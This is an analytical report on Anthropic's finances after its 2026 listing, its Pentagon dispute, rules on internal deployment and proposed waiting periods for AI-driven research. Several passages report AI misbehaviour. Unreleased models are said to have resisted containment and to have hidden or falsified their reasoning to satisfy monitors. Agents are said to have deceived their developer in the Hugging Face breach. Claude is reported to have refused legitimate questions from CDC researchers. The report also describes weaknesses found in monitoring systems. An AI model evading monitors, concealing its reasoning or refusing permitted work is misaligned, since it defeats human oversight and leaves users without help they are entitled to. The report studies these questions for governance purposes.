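The contracts are also the easiest to leave. The first periods without a right to cancel end in January and March 2027, so Anthropic could be out of both contracts by about June. SpaceXAI has the same right to cancel. Infobae's *Anthropic pagará hasta USD 120.500 millones a SpaceX por cómputo* (2026) relays an unconfirmed claim, in a note from an analyst meeting, that the arrangement would end by mid-2027. Musk replied that SpaceX was willing to take the capacity back but he expected the opposite.

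Anthropic held $131.7 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of June. That would pay SpaceXAI's full monthly fee for three and a half years, but there are other bills. Three figures allow a rough estimate of how long Anthropic could last:

- **Commitments:** the $69.8 billion due in the first year comes to $5.8 billion a month. Spread evenly, the rest of the $447.5 billion due by the end of 2030 comes to $9.7 billion a month.
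- **Other costs:** apart from compute and the non-cash charge, Anthropic's operating costs in the third quarter were about $1.9 billion a month.
- **Savings:** cash and short-term investments at the end of September were $131.9 billion, almost the same as in June. The share sale added $79.4 billion.

| Revenue from October 2026 | Savings last | With the money from the share sale |
|---|---|---|
| Stays at $5.65 billion a month | 2.5 years | 3.6 years |
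| Falls by half | 1.7 years | 2.5 years |
| Stops completely | 1.3 years | 1.9 years |

The estimate excludes new contracts, borrowing and interest. The $69.8 billion may include SpaceXAI's fees only until the spring, when Anthropic can first end that contract. If so, keeping all that capacity through September would add at least $9 billion. But some costs, such as partners' fees, would fall along with revenue.

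On these figures, a six-month delay with flat revenue would use up about $12 billion, less than a tenth of Anthropic's savings. The forgone revenue would be larger, about $16 billion over the six months, if revenue would otherwise have risen by $5.4 billion each quarter, as it did in the third.

If Anthropic took the extra year or two that Amodei wants for alignment work and its revenue stayed flat, it could cover the cost from its existing resources. But from late 2027, it would need about double its third-quarter revenue to cover its costs. The company may regard doubling as easy after growing fourteenfold in a year, but it would be much harder with no new models to sell while rivals kept releasing theirs.

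### Lenders and suppliers that need Anthropic to grow

Some of Anthropic's funding becomes more expensive if its revenue falls short. It can issue up to $42 billion of convertible notes to Broadcom to pay rent on chips. UA.News' *Anthropic discloses $895.4 billion in data center commitments* reports that the interest rate is normally 9 percent but rises to 13 percent if Anthropic fails to meet certain revenue conditions. On the full $42 billion, the increase would add almost $1.7 billion in interest in the first year. Broadcom could then also convert the notes at 85 percent of the market price, receiving about 18 percent more shares for the same debt. Google can tie $30 billion of its funding for Anthropic to revenue targets, according to Rijo's (2026) *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes*.

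These terms penalize a company financially for a slow quarter, whatever the cause. A company that misses a target because it held back a dangerous model may pay the same penalty as one whose product failed. The public summaries of the terms include no exception for safety.

Anthropic also owns little of the equipment it uses. It spent only $482 million on property and equipment in the first half of the year, but by the end of June it had signed $321.4 billion of leases that had not yet begun (Global Data Center Hub (2026), *Anthropic's IPO Filing Puts $482 Million of Capex Next to $321.4 Billion*). Other companies borrow to build data centres and buy chips because Anthropic has promised to rent them, so a long slowdown at Anthropic would hurt those companies and their backers. In one $63 billion deal, banks and the investment firm Blackstone are financing a new company that will buy Broadcom's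 equipment and lease it to Anthropic, and Broadcom has guaranteed part of the debt.

Several of Anthropic's suppliers are also shareholders. Amazon, Google and Microsoft have invested in the company, and Nvidia was to buy $10 billion of stock alongside the public offering, according to Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic Officially Prices Its IPO At $83 A Share In $81.3B Debut*. These suppliers benefit from Anthropic's growth through both the value of their shares and sales of chips or computing capacity.

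### What Anthropic tells investors about rivals and safety

Anthropic describes the market for compute as "intensely competitive" and warns that its cloud suppliers, which build their own AI products, could "prioritize their own compute needs". Forlini (2026), in *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute*, also quotes Anthropic's fear that these suppliers may "gain insight" into its business. To depend on them less, Anthropic has started Anthropic Direct, a programme in which it leases chips directly and partners run the data centres.

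thezvi, who read the S-1 closely, considers recursive self-improvement the core of the business plan, under the name "closing the loop". By his account, Anthropic tells investors that it will lose to its rivals if it doesn't achieve this. That is a stronger commercial reason to automate research than the company gives in its essays, where it presents the same process mainly as something the public needs to prepare for. More than 90 percent of the contributions to Anthropic's code in September came from Claude, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic revised S-1* (2026).

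thezvi finds Anthropic willing to accept outside evaluators even if other companies don't, but unwilling to slow development unless the whole industry does. He also thinks the filing plays down both the danger from AI and the company's willingness to pay for safety. A company has an incentive to do this in a prospectus, since any promise to give up revenue is a reason not to buy the shares. But such a promise would count most in a prospectus, because investors could not later complain that they hadn't been told.

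In its amended filing, Anthropic said it was considering a change to its Responsible Scaling Policy to address the risk that safety work falls behind capability. The change would require people to review decisions in some research and development processes. This would prevent "full" recursive self-improvement in those processes but slow them somewhat.

Enforcing rules against misuse can also cost a company money, because it loses the payments of customers it removes. Anthropic estimated that 5 to 7 percent of its revenue in the first nine months of 2026 came from customers that violated its usage policy, according to Cape Fear Advisors. That is between $1.7 billion and $2.3 billion. The estimate doesn't show how serious the violations were.

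### Who can resist the pressure

Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, so its directors must balance shareholders' financial interests against the interests of people the company affects and its stated purpose, the responsible development of advanced AI for humanity's long-term benefit. This duty protects directors who put safety ahead of profit but does little to require them to do so. Under Delaware law, only shareholders can sue over how directors strike the balance, so people harmed by a model's release cannot sue on those grounds.

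The Long-Term Benefit Trust has more direct power. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes it as an independent body of trustees with no financial stake in the company. A special class of shares generally lets the trustees elect and remove a majority of the board. A board they had chosen could replace a chief executive who insisted on a reckless release. But the trustees do not approve individual releases, and they would have to learn of a problem in time. thezvi thinks the trust looks like a body for good corporate governance rather than AI safety, although Anthropic lists AI safety among the trustees' fields of expertise.

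The co-founders hold a single share that carries 50.1 percent of the votes on ordinary matters, including the election of the remaining directors. Other investors therefore cannot outvote them on these matters, however much stock they buy. According to thezvi, the founders and employees together can also overrule the trust. The founders can thus stop shareholders from making the company less cautious, but with employees' support they could also remove a check on themselves. They have large fortunes at stake, and in the offering they sold 23.65 million shares for almost $2 billion.

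Employees other than the founders receive special shares that let them vote only on limited matters. The shares have no financial value, and thezvi says almost all of the votes depend on how much stock employees have pledged to charity. This gives some influence to people who understand the models and want their money to do good. But many employees also own ordinary stock or options, so they lose money if a delay lowers the share price. An employee whose stock was worth $3 million at the offering price had about $4 million when trading opened the next morning. Pledging stock to charity only partly removes the conflict, since the charity receives more if the price rises.

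Public shareholders have just under half the votes, so they mostly apply pressure by selling. Before the offering, some investors had cut their valuation of Anthropic from about $2 trillion to $1.5 trillion after the company disclosed financial details at an investor event. The founders' votes cannot prevent a fall like that, which makes it more expensive to raise money by selling shares and to reward staff with them.

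### The pledge to pause

Anthropic published its first Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023, promising to stop training more capable models if it could not put adequate safeguards in place first. It dropped that promise in February 2026. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reported that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. The new version's requirements include published plans for safety work and regular risk reports. It took effect on 24 February, the day staff began using Mythos Preview.

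The company's reason was a version of Karnofsky's "inaction risk". If a careful developer paused, less careful ones would set the pace, and the one that paused could no longer do safety research on the best models or influence the industry. The argument makes sense if one developer's pause has no effect on the others. It also implies that the original promise was a mistake in 2023, because Anthropic had rivals then too.

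The new policy requires Anthropic to take more care when it is further ahead, as the leader does in *Racing to the Precipice*. Unlike the mutual restraint that Fudenberg and Koh modelled, the policy depends on how far ahead Anthropic judges itself to be, not on whether its rivals are holding back. If every developer adopted it, none would pause during a close race, which is when the danger is greatest in the *Racing to the Precipice* model.

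On the day of the listing, Amodei promised, with no such condition, that Anthropic would take as long as necessary to be confident that its systems were safe and would remain under human control. "We will not bend to either business or political pressure," he wrote in the same message, reproduced in Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO*. This was nine months after the policy change and in the same year that Anthropic clashed with the Pentagon over military use. The promise, which is clearer than the policy but has no procedures attached, would conflict with it if Anthropic were in a close race with a model it wasn't confident about.

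### The race to the top

Amodei's broader defence of competing at the frontier is that Anthropic can start a "race to the top". He argues that if Anthropic shows a careful developer can succeed commercially, rivals will copy its practices to win customers and staff. Semafor's *Anthropic reportedly preparing for IPO* (2025) summarises his view that businesses want models they can control and understand, and that avoiding disaster requires the same qualities. On listing day he said the goal was to improve the industry "regardless of whether Anthropic is winning or losing at any given time".

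AI companies have followed one another in adopting some safety practices. OpenAI published its Preparedness Framework three months after Anthropic's first scaling policy, and Google DeepMind followed with a similar framework in May 2024. In September 2026 Anthropic committed to having outside evaluators work inside the company, and Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same, according to the news agency ANI. Each practice was visible and fairly cheap, and a company that refused would have looked bad.

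Companies can also copy each other in loosening safety commitments. In April 2025 OpenAI gave itself room to relax its requirements in response to a less careful rival, and ten months later Anthropic made its commitment to pause depend on whether it was ahead of its competitors. No other company copied Anthropic's original promise to stop in a way that meant giving anything up, and Anthropic eventually abandoned it.

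Customers help only partly, because they mainly reward the kinds of safety they can see, as Askell and colleagues expected. The reaction to Fable's data retention is a harder case for Amodei, because the safeguard itself seems to have put customers off.

Other critics object to Anthropic being in the race at all. A coalition of advocacy groups is suing it and other developers, alleging that they knowingly built models capable of catastrophic harm. In most versions of Armstrong and colleagues' model, adding a team makes a disaster more likely even if its members mean well. Amodei can reply that the race would have gone on without Anthropic, with worse safety practices. That was plausible when the company was small, but it is less so now that Anthropic sometimes has the strongest model on the market and its releases are part of the reason its rivals hurry.

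### OpenAI and Google

OpenAI is private and has published no comparable account of its finances. According to Asianet Newsable, it is not expected to list its shares before 2027. In November 2025 Altman put OpenAI's compute commitments at about $1.4 trillion over eight years, or $175 billion a year. Its revenue was reported in September 2026 as nearly $70 billion a year, an uncertain figure that is well under half of those yearly commitments. Anthropic's commitments up to the end of 2030 average about $105 billion a year, against revenue of $68 billion a year at the third-quarter pace. Altman's figure is older and may include plans as well as firm contracts, but it suggests that OpenAI needs even more growth than Anthropic to pay its bills.

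Google can pay for AI with money from its other businesses. Its parent, Alphabet, had revenue of more than $400 billion in 2025, mostly from advertising, and SiliconANGLE reported in July 2026 that Alphabet planned capital spending of $195 billion to $205 billion for the year. That is almost three times what Anthropic owes under all its commitments in the year to September 2027. Google is also a supplier to Anthropic and a shareholder in it, so it earns money when Anthropic succeeds. It could hold back a model for a year without worrying about its creditors. But it has to defend its search business, which Microsoft set out to attack with Bing Chat.

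## Governments as customers and regulators

Anthropic also warned investors in its stock-market filing about its dispute with the US government, which began because the Pentagon wanted to be free to use Claude in ways that Anthropic thought unsafe. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction*, reports that the company saw a risk of "significant reputational harm" however the lawsuits end, and feared that customers would delay purchases or demand extra protection in their contracts. Meanwhile, California, New York and the European Union were introducing rules meant to make developers more careful.

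### The Pentagon's ultimatum

American intelligence and defence agencies have used Claude since 2024. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) describes what followed, mostly from undisputed facts. In July 2025 the Pentagon awarded Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. By January 2026 Anthropic's terms let the Pentagon use Claude for foreign intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations, but they had always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which weapons kill without human control.

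In autumn 2025 the Pentagon wanted Claude on a new platform and told Anthropic to accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of its restrictions but kept two of them. On 24 February 2026 Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, met Amodei, called the company's concerns "understandable" and gave it until 5 p.m. on 27 February to agree. If it refused, he would treat it as a danger to national security by designating it a supply-chain risk and cutting it off from the Pentagon, the Pentagon's partners and other agencies. Alternatively, he might treat it as indispensable and use the Defense Production Act, a law for securing essential supplies, to make it provide Claude without the limits.

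Amodei publicly refused on 26 February. The next afternoon, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products. About an hour later, Hegseth announced the designation and barred military contractors from doing any business with the company. He signed the formal papers on 3 March. The next morning, Emil Michael, the Pentagon's negotiator, wrote to Amodei about the latest contract draft, "I think we are very close here."

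Anthropic's weaker policy on pausing development also took effect on 24 February, while the company was refusing to relax its limits on what a customer could do with its models.

### Who decides whether a use is safe

Anthropic's objections were largely about Claude's reliability. The company thought Claude was not dependable enough for lethal autonomous warfare, where a mistake could be grave. It also argued that AI allows kinds of surveillance that existing law was not written to address, and that Claude might collect more information about Americans than its user intended. Amodei repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

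The Pentagon replied that it, not a private company, must decide what its AI tools can safely do. Its spokesman, Sean Parnell, said in February that the Pentagon had no interest in mass surveillance of Americans, which is illegal, or in autonomous weapons that operate without human involvement, according to the radio station WFMD. If so, Anthropic's two limits would have restricted the Pentagon little in practice, and the argument was mainly about control.

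There is a reasonable case for that control. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, objects to the uncertainty created when a supplier keeps control over lawful uses of a model the military depends on. Michael said Anthropic's leaders told him in December that the Pentagon would have to call the company in real time to ask for an exception. No commander would want to wait for a software supplier's permission during an operation.

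The claim that Anthropic might sabotage Claude was much weaker. The two limits were contract terms that Anthropic had no technical means to enforce, since it could not see the Pentagon's prompts and could not alter or shut down a model after the Pentagon deployed it. The Pentagon also tests each new version before approving it. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) notes that the government eventually dropped its claim that Anthropic could manipulate the government version of Claude after deployment.

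A model trained to refuse some requests may refuse at a bad moment. The government had evidence that Claude had refused to answer researchers at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, according to Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War's Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026). The agency had been using the ordinary commercial version, and Anthropic worked with it to fix the problem. The incident is a better reason to test military models carefully than to treat the developer as a threat.

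In this case the developer itself doubted that its model was safe, unlike in the earlier cases, where the developer wanted to release a model and other people had the doubts. The developer's customer was a government that could punish it for having these doubts.

### The contracts at stake and the rivals

The agreement was worth at most about two days of Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026. The ban on contractors was far more dangerous. Taken literally, it covered Amazon, Google and Microsoft, which serve the military and also supply much of Anthropic's computing capacity. Anthropic told the court that if the measures took effect, it would lose 50 to 100 percent of its revenue from defence contractors and related customers, and "multiple billions of dollars" of revenue in 2026. The government did not rebut those figures.

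Hegseth had told Anthropic that the Pentagon had many other suppliers who had never raised such concerns. As the Pentagon cut ties with Anthropic, OpenAI announced its own supply deal. In a leaked internal memo, Amodei called the safeguards in OpenAI's deal "safety theater". Employees of OpenAI and Google, acting in a personal capacity, filed a brief supporting Anthropic, according to the docket in the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

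The Pentagon's threat was stronger because other companies were willing to supply the Pentagon. If every leading developer had insisted on the same two limits, the Pentagon could not have replaced Anthropic's model with an equally capable one on better terms. A firm that slows down alone faces the same problem in Fudenberg and Koh's model.

The dispute is stronger evidence of Anthropic's willingness to make sacrifices than the Mythos Preview release is, because the company refused Hegseth after he told it what the punishment would be. But the two limits concern how a customer uses Claude, so keeping them did not slow Anthropic's own research.

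Anthropic has not suffered much so far, partly because a court suspended the harshest measures in March and partly because the government still wanted Anthropic's best model. On 17 April, Amodei and senior White House officials discussed working together on Mythos, and news reports around then said the National Security Agency had begun deploying it. A developer is harder to punish when the government needs its model, which gives even a cautious company another reason to stay at the frontier.

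### Two courts and two laws

The Pentagon had designated Anthropic under two laws, so the company filed two lawsuits on 9 March. Judge Rita Lin in California temporarily blocked the first designation in March and ruled against it in full on 27 August. The D.C. Circuit appeals court refused in April to suspend the second designation. It weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm" to one company against interference with the military during a conflict, according to MeriTalk's *Federal Court Denies Anthropic’s Bid to Temporarily Block DOD Blacklisting*. The court upheld the designation 2–1 on 25 September.

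| | California district court | D.C. Circuit |
|---|---|---|
| Law behind the designation | Section 3252 of the military code | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act |
| Source of the risk | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
| Conduct covered | Sabotage, malicious functions or other subversion | Sabotage, malicious functions or other manipulation |
| Hostile motive needed | Yes | No |
| Why the Pentagon acted, in the court's view | To punish public criticism | Because Anthropic refused a contract term |
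| Result | Designation set aside | Designation upheld |

The D.C. Circuit did not dispute Lin's reading of the narrower law she applied. It accepted that Anthropic may have "noble intentions" but held that the broader law depends on "what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it", as quoted in ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). Training Claude to refuse certain tasks therefore counted as manipulating it. Judge Karen Henderson dissented, warning that the government could now designate as a supply chain risk any contractor that enforces lawful restrictions the government dislikes, according to National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban*.

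The two courts disagreed more directly about the Pentagon's motives. Lin pointed to the Pentagon's complaints about Anthropic's "hostile manner through the press". The D.C. Circuit replied that the Pentagon had tolerated years of Anthropic's advocacy and kept negotiating. Either finding is discouraging for a developer that wants to set limits. It risks retaliation for explaining its limits in public if the Pentagon was punishing speech, and it can be excluded just for insisting on them if the Pentagon was only enforcing a contract demand.

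Seventeen former national security officials similarly argued in a 20 October brief that no company can keep a promise of safe development "if any safeguard DOD dislikes invites a supply-chain risk designation" (quoted in MeriTalk, *Former National Security Officials Warn Anthropic Ruling Threatens Federal AI Procurement*).

For now, the Pentagon can remove Claude from its systems, and contractors cannot use it for Pentagon work. They can use it elsewhere, and other agencies can still buy it. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, and the government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Two days later, Morse (2026, *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*) predicted that the court would probably grant the request, because it has reversed pro-executive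 rulings in three major cases since 2018.

### Export controls and Fable 5's suspension

Anthropic also came under American export controls in the summer of 2026, and that same summer it suspended Fable 5 for about 18 days. The controls may have caused the suspension, because they restrict who may receive a technology, and a company that cannot quickly screen its customers may have to switch a model off for everyone. But a company might also withdraw a model over a fault in its safeguards, so the episode is weak evidence that the US government can make a developer take a model off the market.

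### The argument from rivalry with China

The usual argument against slowing down is that if American companies held back, Chinese companies would keep going and catch up, and their government could use the best models for surveillance, cyberattacks and war. This is a version of Karnofsky's inaction risk in which the less careful developer answers to an authoritarian state. Anthropic, which shares part of this worry, warned in its filing that authoritarian governments could use AI to build surveillance states, and said it was committed to helping free societies prevent this.

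The risk of a pause depends on how far ahead the American companies are. Artificial Analysis, which combines several benchmarks into one index, scored Claude Opus 5.5 at 58 in late September 2026. SiliconANGLE reported that Xiaomi claimed 46.3 on the same index for its newest model and put two other Chinese models at 45 and 44. All three Chinese models are open-weight, so anyone can download them.

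A gap of almost 12 points is substantial, but the index measures it in points, not months, so it does not show how long the United States could pause without losing its lead. The index also covers only models that outsiders can test. Anthropic had three finished but unreleased models in early November, and Chinese companies may have had some too.

The evidence is better for short pauses. OpenAI stopped training its most capable models on 20 September, and nine days later an American model still led the index by a wide margin. An 11-day stop by one company did not give China the lead. Taking the year or two that Amodei wants for alignment work might, especially if Bostrom is right that leads are only a few months long.

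Having a large lead is also a reason to give up some of it for safety, as in *Racing to the Precipice*. Anyone who argues for speed because China is close behind should accept more caution when the gap grows.

Axios reported that on 25 September the United States announced a channel for reporting AI incidents and a regular dialogue with China. This falls far short of an agreement to slow down, but it could help each side know what the other is doing, which is necessary for the kind of restraint that Fudenberg and Koh describe.

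The Pentagon's treatment of Anthropic fits poorly with the China argument. The former officials warned that excluding the company could cut the government off from advanced AI while it competes with China. By December the government had also restricted the Chinese developer DeepSeek. *DeepSeek Order Raises Stakes For AI Supply Chain Diligence* (Howard and Lerman, 2026) describes those restrictions as a sign that supply-chain powers are becoming more important. Washington has thus used such powers against a Chinese developer and also against an American one for setting limits on its model.

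### The White House accord

Trump said in late September that the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes", CBS News reported. On 29 September he vowed never to "stifle" AI, according to the Associated Press. The same day, he and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed an accord on what the White House called superintelligence. Anthropic had lost to the administration in the D.C. Circuit four days earlier.

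The companies agreed to internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. Trump called the accord "morally binding", but NDTV Profit noted that it is voluntary and unenforceable in court. Outside auditors could still be useful, particularly for unreleased models. But a company under pressure can leave or reinterpret the accord without legal penalty, much as Anthropic and OpenAI have rewritten their own policies.

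### What the law requires

Binding rules have come from American states and the European Union. California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, covers developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations and places its heaviest duties on those with annual revenue above $500 million. New York's RAISE Act uses nearly the same text and takes effect on 1 January 2027. The EU's AI Act regulates general-purpose models that pose a "systemic risk", which it presumes for any model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations. A code of practice explains how developers can comply, and companies that don't sign it have to show compliance in some other way.

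| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | EU AI Act and code |
|---|---|---|---|
| At release | Public report on the model | Public report on the model | Detailed report to the European AI Office |
| For internal use | Confidential risk summary to the state's emergency office, about every three months | Similar summary to a state office | General safety framework; further duties unclear |
| Serious incidents | Within 15 days, or 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent | Within 72 hours | Within 2 to 15 days, depending on severity |
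| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for repeat violations | 3 percent of worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher |

Both state laws also require a developer to publish and follow a plan for managing catastrophic risks, including those from internal use. The developer must review its safeguards when it decides to release a model or to use it "extensively" inside the company. But *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) points out that neither law defines "extensively".

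It is less clear how European rules apply to internal use. The AI Act covers a system that a company puts into service for its own use, but exempts systems developed and used only for scientific research. Delaney and colleagues think the code arguably covers internal use, because its definition of "use" includes use by the developer. The code also calls for a description of how the model helps to develop other models, but it requires the detailed report only when a company puts the model on the market.

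Illinois's SB 315 is outside both comparisons, so they do not show whether it treats internal use any differently.

### Why the rules favour keeping a model inside

Mythos Preview, for example, was used internally for six weeks before it was announced. On a three-month schedule, that whole period could have fallen between two confidential summaries. But SB 53 required a published report when the model was supplied to outside customers, even though only a few dozen organisations had access. The law requires no such report for a model that a company never releases, like the one behind most of the Hugging Face attack.

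The law therefore gives developers some reason to keep a model internal, but a weak one for a company that wants to sell. Anthropic already writes system cards, so the report adds little work. California's maximum fine of $1 million is less than Anthropic took in every eight minutes in the third quarter of 2026. A European fine of 3% of annual revenue would be larger, at about $138 million based on Anthropic's 2025 revenue and about $2 billion based on its third-quarter 2026 pace.

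The difference matters more when a company is already unsure whether to release a model. A researcher-level model may be worth more as a source of research than as a product. Releasing it would mean telling rivals and regulators what it can do, preparing defences against misuse, and facing lawsuits if customers came to harm. These burdens grow with the danger of the model, so the rules most encourage companies to withhold the models that outsiders most need to know about.

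Kwon and Casper identify two further problems. First, the rules are written for products that stay the same between releases, but a company can retrain an internal model or connect it to new systems at any time. The state laws don't define which changes call for an updated report, and in Europe the developer decides whether a change is significant enough to require a new assessment. Second, regulators cannot tell for themselves which internal models exist. They can learn about released models from users, journalists and competitors, but they learn about internal ones only from the company.

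Kwon and Casper contrast this with nuclear plants, where inspectors work on site, and with the drug industry, where companies must submit trial plans and results before they can sell a drug. Those regulators see the product while its risks are still poorly understood.

One solution is to require more of companies when they use models internally, so that releasing those models adds fewer duties. A proposed federal bill that Kwon and Casper examined would do the reverse, because its penalties apply only when a company releases a model. Other proposals from autumn 2026 would go beyond reporting requirements and restrict internal use.

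### What developers could disclose

Delaney and colleagues would require a developer to report whenever it internally deployed a substantially more capable or riskier model, instead of on a fixed schedule. The report would explain why the model is safe. Mythos Preview would have required one in February. Each report would cover the risks of the model misbehaving and of an employee misusing it, and would assess whether the model or the employee has the means, motive and opportunity to cause harm. Developers would share details of their defences against employee misuse only with regulators, since those details could help someone plan a theft.

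Charnock, Moreno and colleagues (2026), in *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?*, propose more specific questions, including these:

- What share of the company's internal AI use runs on unreleased models?
- How long do models work without human direction: minutes, hours or days?
- How much of what changes in the training process does a human expert review?
- Has the company tried to make its models fool its monitors?
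- Who can use the models, and for what may they not use them?

In the 2026 incidents, an honest answer to the second question would have drawn attention to OpenAI's long-horizon model, and an answer to the fourth might have exposed the weaknesses that METR and Redwood later found in OpenAI's monitoring. Charnock and colleagues cite a similar example at Anthropic, where a METR researcher spent three weeks attacking part of the internal monitoring and found several new vulnerabilities.

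They also want benchmark results after every major internal update or every 90 days, whichever comes first. They would cover any model that does sensitive work inside a company, even if customers can also buy it. This is sensible because staff may be using a less restricted version.

Disclosure can reveal a company's plans to its rivals. If a company reported moving much of its compute to internal research, for example, its rivals might speed up in response. Charnock and colleagues therefore propose publishing summaries and giving sensitive details only to regulators or trusted outsiders.

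A confidential report to a state office avoids alarming rivals, but it also can't reassure them that a company is holding back. A regulator or an outside evaluator could help reassure them by publicly confirming that the company had kept to an agreed limit, without revealing how its models work.

### How the rules have worked so far

There has been little enforcement to judge by. New York's law is not yet in force, although WXXI News reported that developers had to register from November 2026. California's law has applied for most of a year, but the summaries of internal risk are confidential, so the public cannot judge their quality.

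The Hugging Face breach shows how narrow California's SB 53 can be. Under the law, a loss of control over a model is reportable only if it causes death or injury. A model deceiving its developer to get around controls is also reportable, but only if this happens outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour and shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. OpenAI's agents injured nobody, so whether the law required a report depends on how one reads the deception clause.

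California's lawsuit against OpenAI, filed in November, may show more clearly than these reporting duties what the state can demand. A Federal Trade Commission official confirmed to Reuters on 30 September that the agency was investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other developers. Both steps came after the summer's incidents, when the breach was already public.

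## The autumn 2026 dispute over waiting periods and internal-only models

The laws in force by late 2026 require developers to report on their models, but none limits how soon a company may use a new model to build the next one. That autumn, the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI, some of their employees, two members of Congress and outside critics proposed limits. They disagreed mostly about how long a delay is enough and whether a company should be allowed to use a model internally that it considers too risky to sell.

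### Pressure from staff

At the end of July 2026, more than 1,100 employees of frontier developers signed a statement called "Pacing the Frontier". Amodei and several chief scientists and co-founders also signed, according to The AI Daily Brief's *The AI Industry Asks Government to Slow It Down* (2026). The signatories asked the American government to support an international effort to build the "technical and governance tools" for pacing automated AI development. *How to pace the US frontier*, by the forecasting group AI Futures Project, uses "pacing" to mean controlling when developers in a country, or worldwide, build AI above a given level of capability.

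The signatories asked for tools that would make a slowdown possible, but their request didn't commit anyone to slowing down. Critics quickly pointed out that the industry was asking Washington to stop work that the companies could stop themselves. This criticism is unfair to junior researchers, who can only resign, but fairer to chief executives.

*Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, an Axios report published on 24 November (Mills, 2026), drew on more than two dozen sources. They said many employees at the two companies no longer believed their best unreleased models could be safely released. In internal tests, the sources said, the models had been difficult or impossible to contain, and some had hidden their reasoning or written a false version of it to satisfy monitors. People at both companies were debating whether to stop releasing frontier models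 and keep them for internal use.

Mills does not name her sources, the models or the tests, or say how many employees share the worry. Some of her sources work outside the two companies, and people who talk to a reporter are likely to be more alarmed than their colleagues. The companies were also still selling new models. Anthropic had released Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 on 9 November, and thezvi's *AI #196* mentions that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 versions of Astra and Sol were out by late November. So the doubts must have concerned later models, or managers must have overruled them.

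Mills reports that Alpöge used an unreleased research version of Claude for his proof of the Riemann hypothesis. In the article, Anthropic's spokesperson replies, "Keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe."

### Anthropic's delay and Amodei's request to Congress

In June Anthropic had called for a coordinated and verifiable way for developers to slow down or pause, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic urges a coordinated, verifiable pause for frontier AI*. By November it had taken some steps alone. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published on 30 November, set out those steps and the law he wanted. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* and other reports give the details:

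- Anthropic moved the start of pretraining for its next model from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks, and will extend it if security and alignment are not good enough by then.
- It put general releases of new frontier models on hold until it is better at detecting misuse.
- It postponed the full internal deployment of one frontier model.
- For 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, it will not use that model for research meant to make future models more capable. Work on safety, security and alignment is exempt.

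Amodei said no incident had prompted the delay in pretraining. Anthropic used the time to move staff to security and monitoring, and it found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems. Outsiders don't know how serious the issues were, so they can't tell whether this number is reassuring.

Amodei asked Congress for risk assessments, independent testing, outside evaluators working inside each company, a speed limit on recursive self-improvement, and safety conditions that developers must meet before their models pass certain levels of capability. The speed limit would be a waiting period of 60 to 90 days, which a qualified agency could lengthen. He compares it to a control rod, which keeps the chain reaction in a nuclear reactor from running away.

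His law would cover models that never go on sale. Companies would have to assess the risks each time they began training a frontier model or deploying one internally, and the government could block either step. This would fill much of the gap that Kwon and Casper found in existing rules. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Thezvi quotes Amodei as wanting states to remain free to set stricter rules in most areas, and companies to remain liable for harm even if they have complied with the law. Thezvi agrees with both points but doubts that risk assessments and audits would constrain companies much, because companies could game them.

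### How much a waiting period slows research

During a waiting period, researchers keep using the previous model, so the time they lose depends on how much better the new one is. If it would let them work *g* times as fast, the work they complete in a wait of *W* days would have taken *W*/*g* days with the new model. They therefore lose *W* × (1 − 1/*g*) days.

| Speed of research with the new model | Lost in a 14-day wait | Lost in a 60-day wait | Lost in a 90-day wait |
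|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 times as fast | 2 days | 10 days | 15 days |
| 2 times as fast | 7 days | 30 days | 45 days |
| 5 times as fast | 11 days | 48 days | 72 days |

The company makes this sacrifice again with every new model. The sacrifice is small while each model is a modest improvement and large once each model is a leap, which is the situation Amodei fears. That is a good feature in a safety rule, but it also means a company would be most tempted to break the rule when it mattered most.

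Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, estimated the effect of waiting periods with the AI Futures Project's forecasting model. If Anthropic kept to a 14-day wait throughout the acceleration, full automation of AI research would come about two weeks later, and automation of nearly all white-collar work about four weeks later. A wait of 60 to 90 days would delay them by about two months and three and a half to five months, respectively. These are medians with wide uncertainty. The longer delays also assume that the rule would cover every small improvement to a model, since a company could otherwise stay under the threshold by improving its models in small steps.

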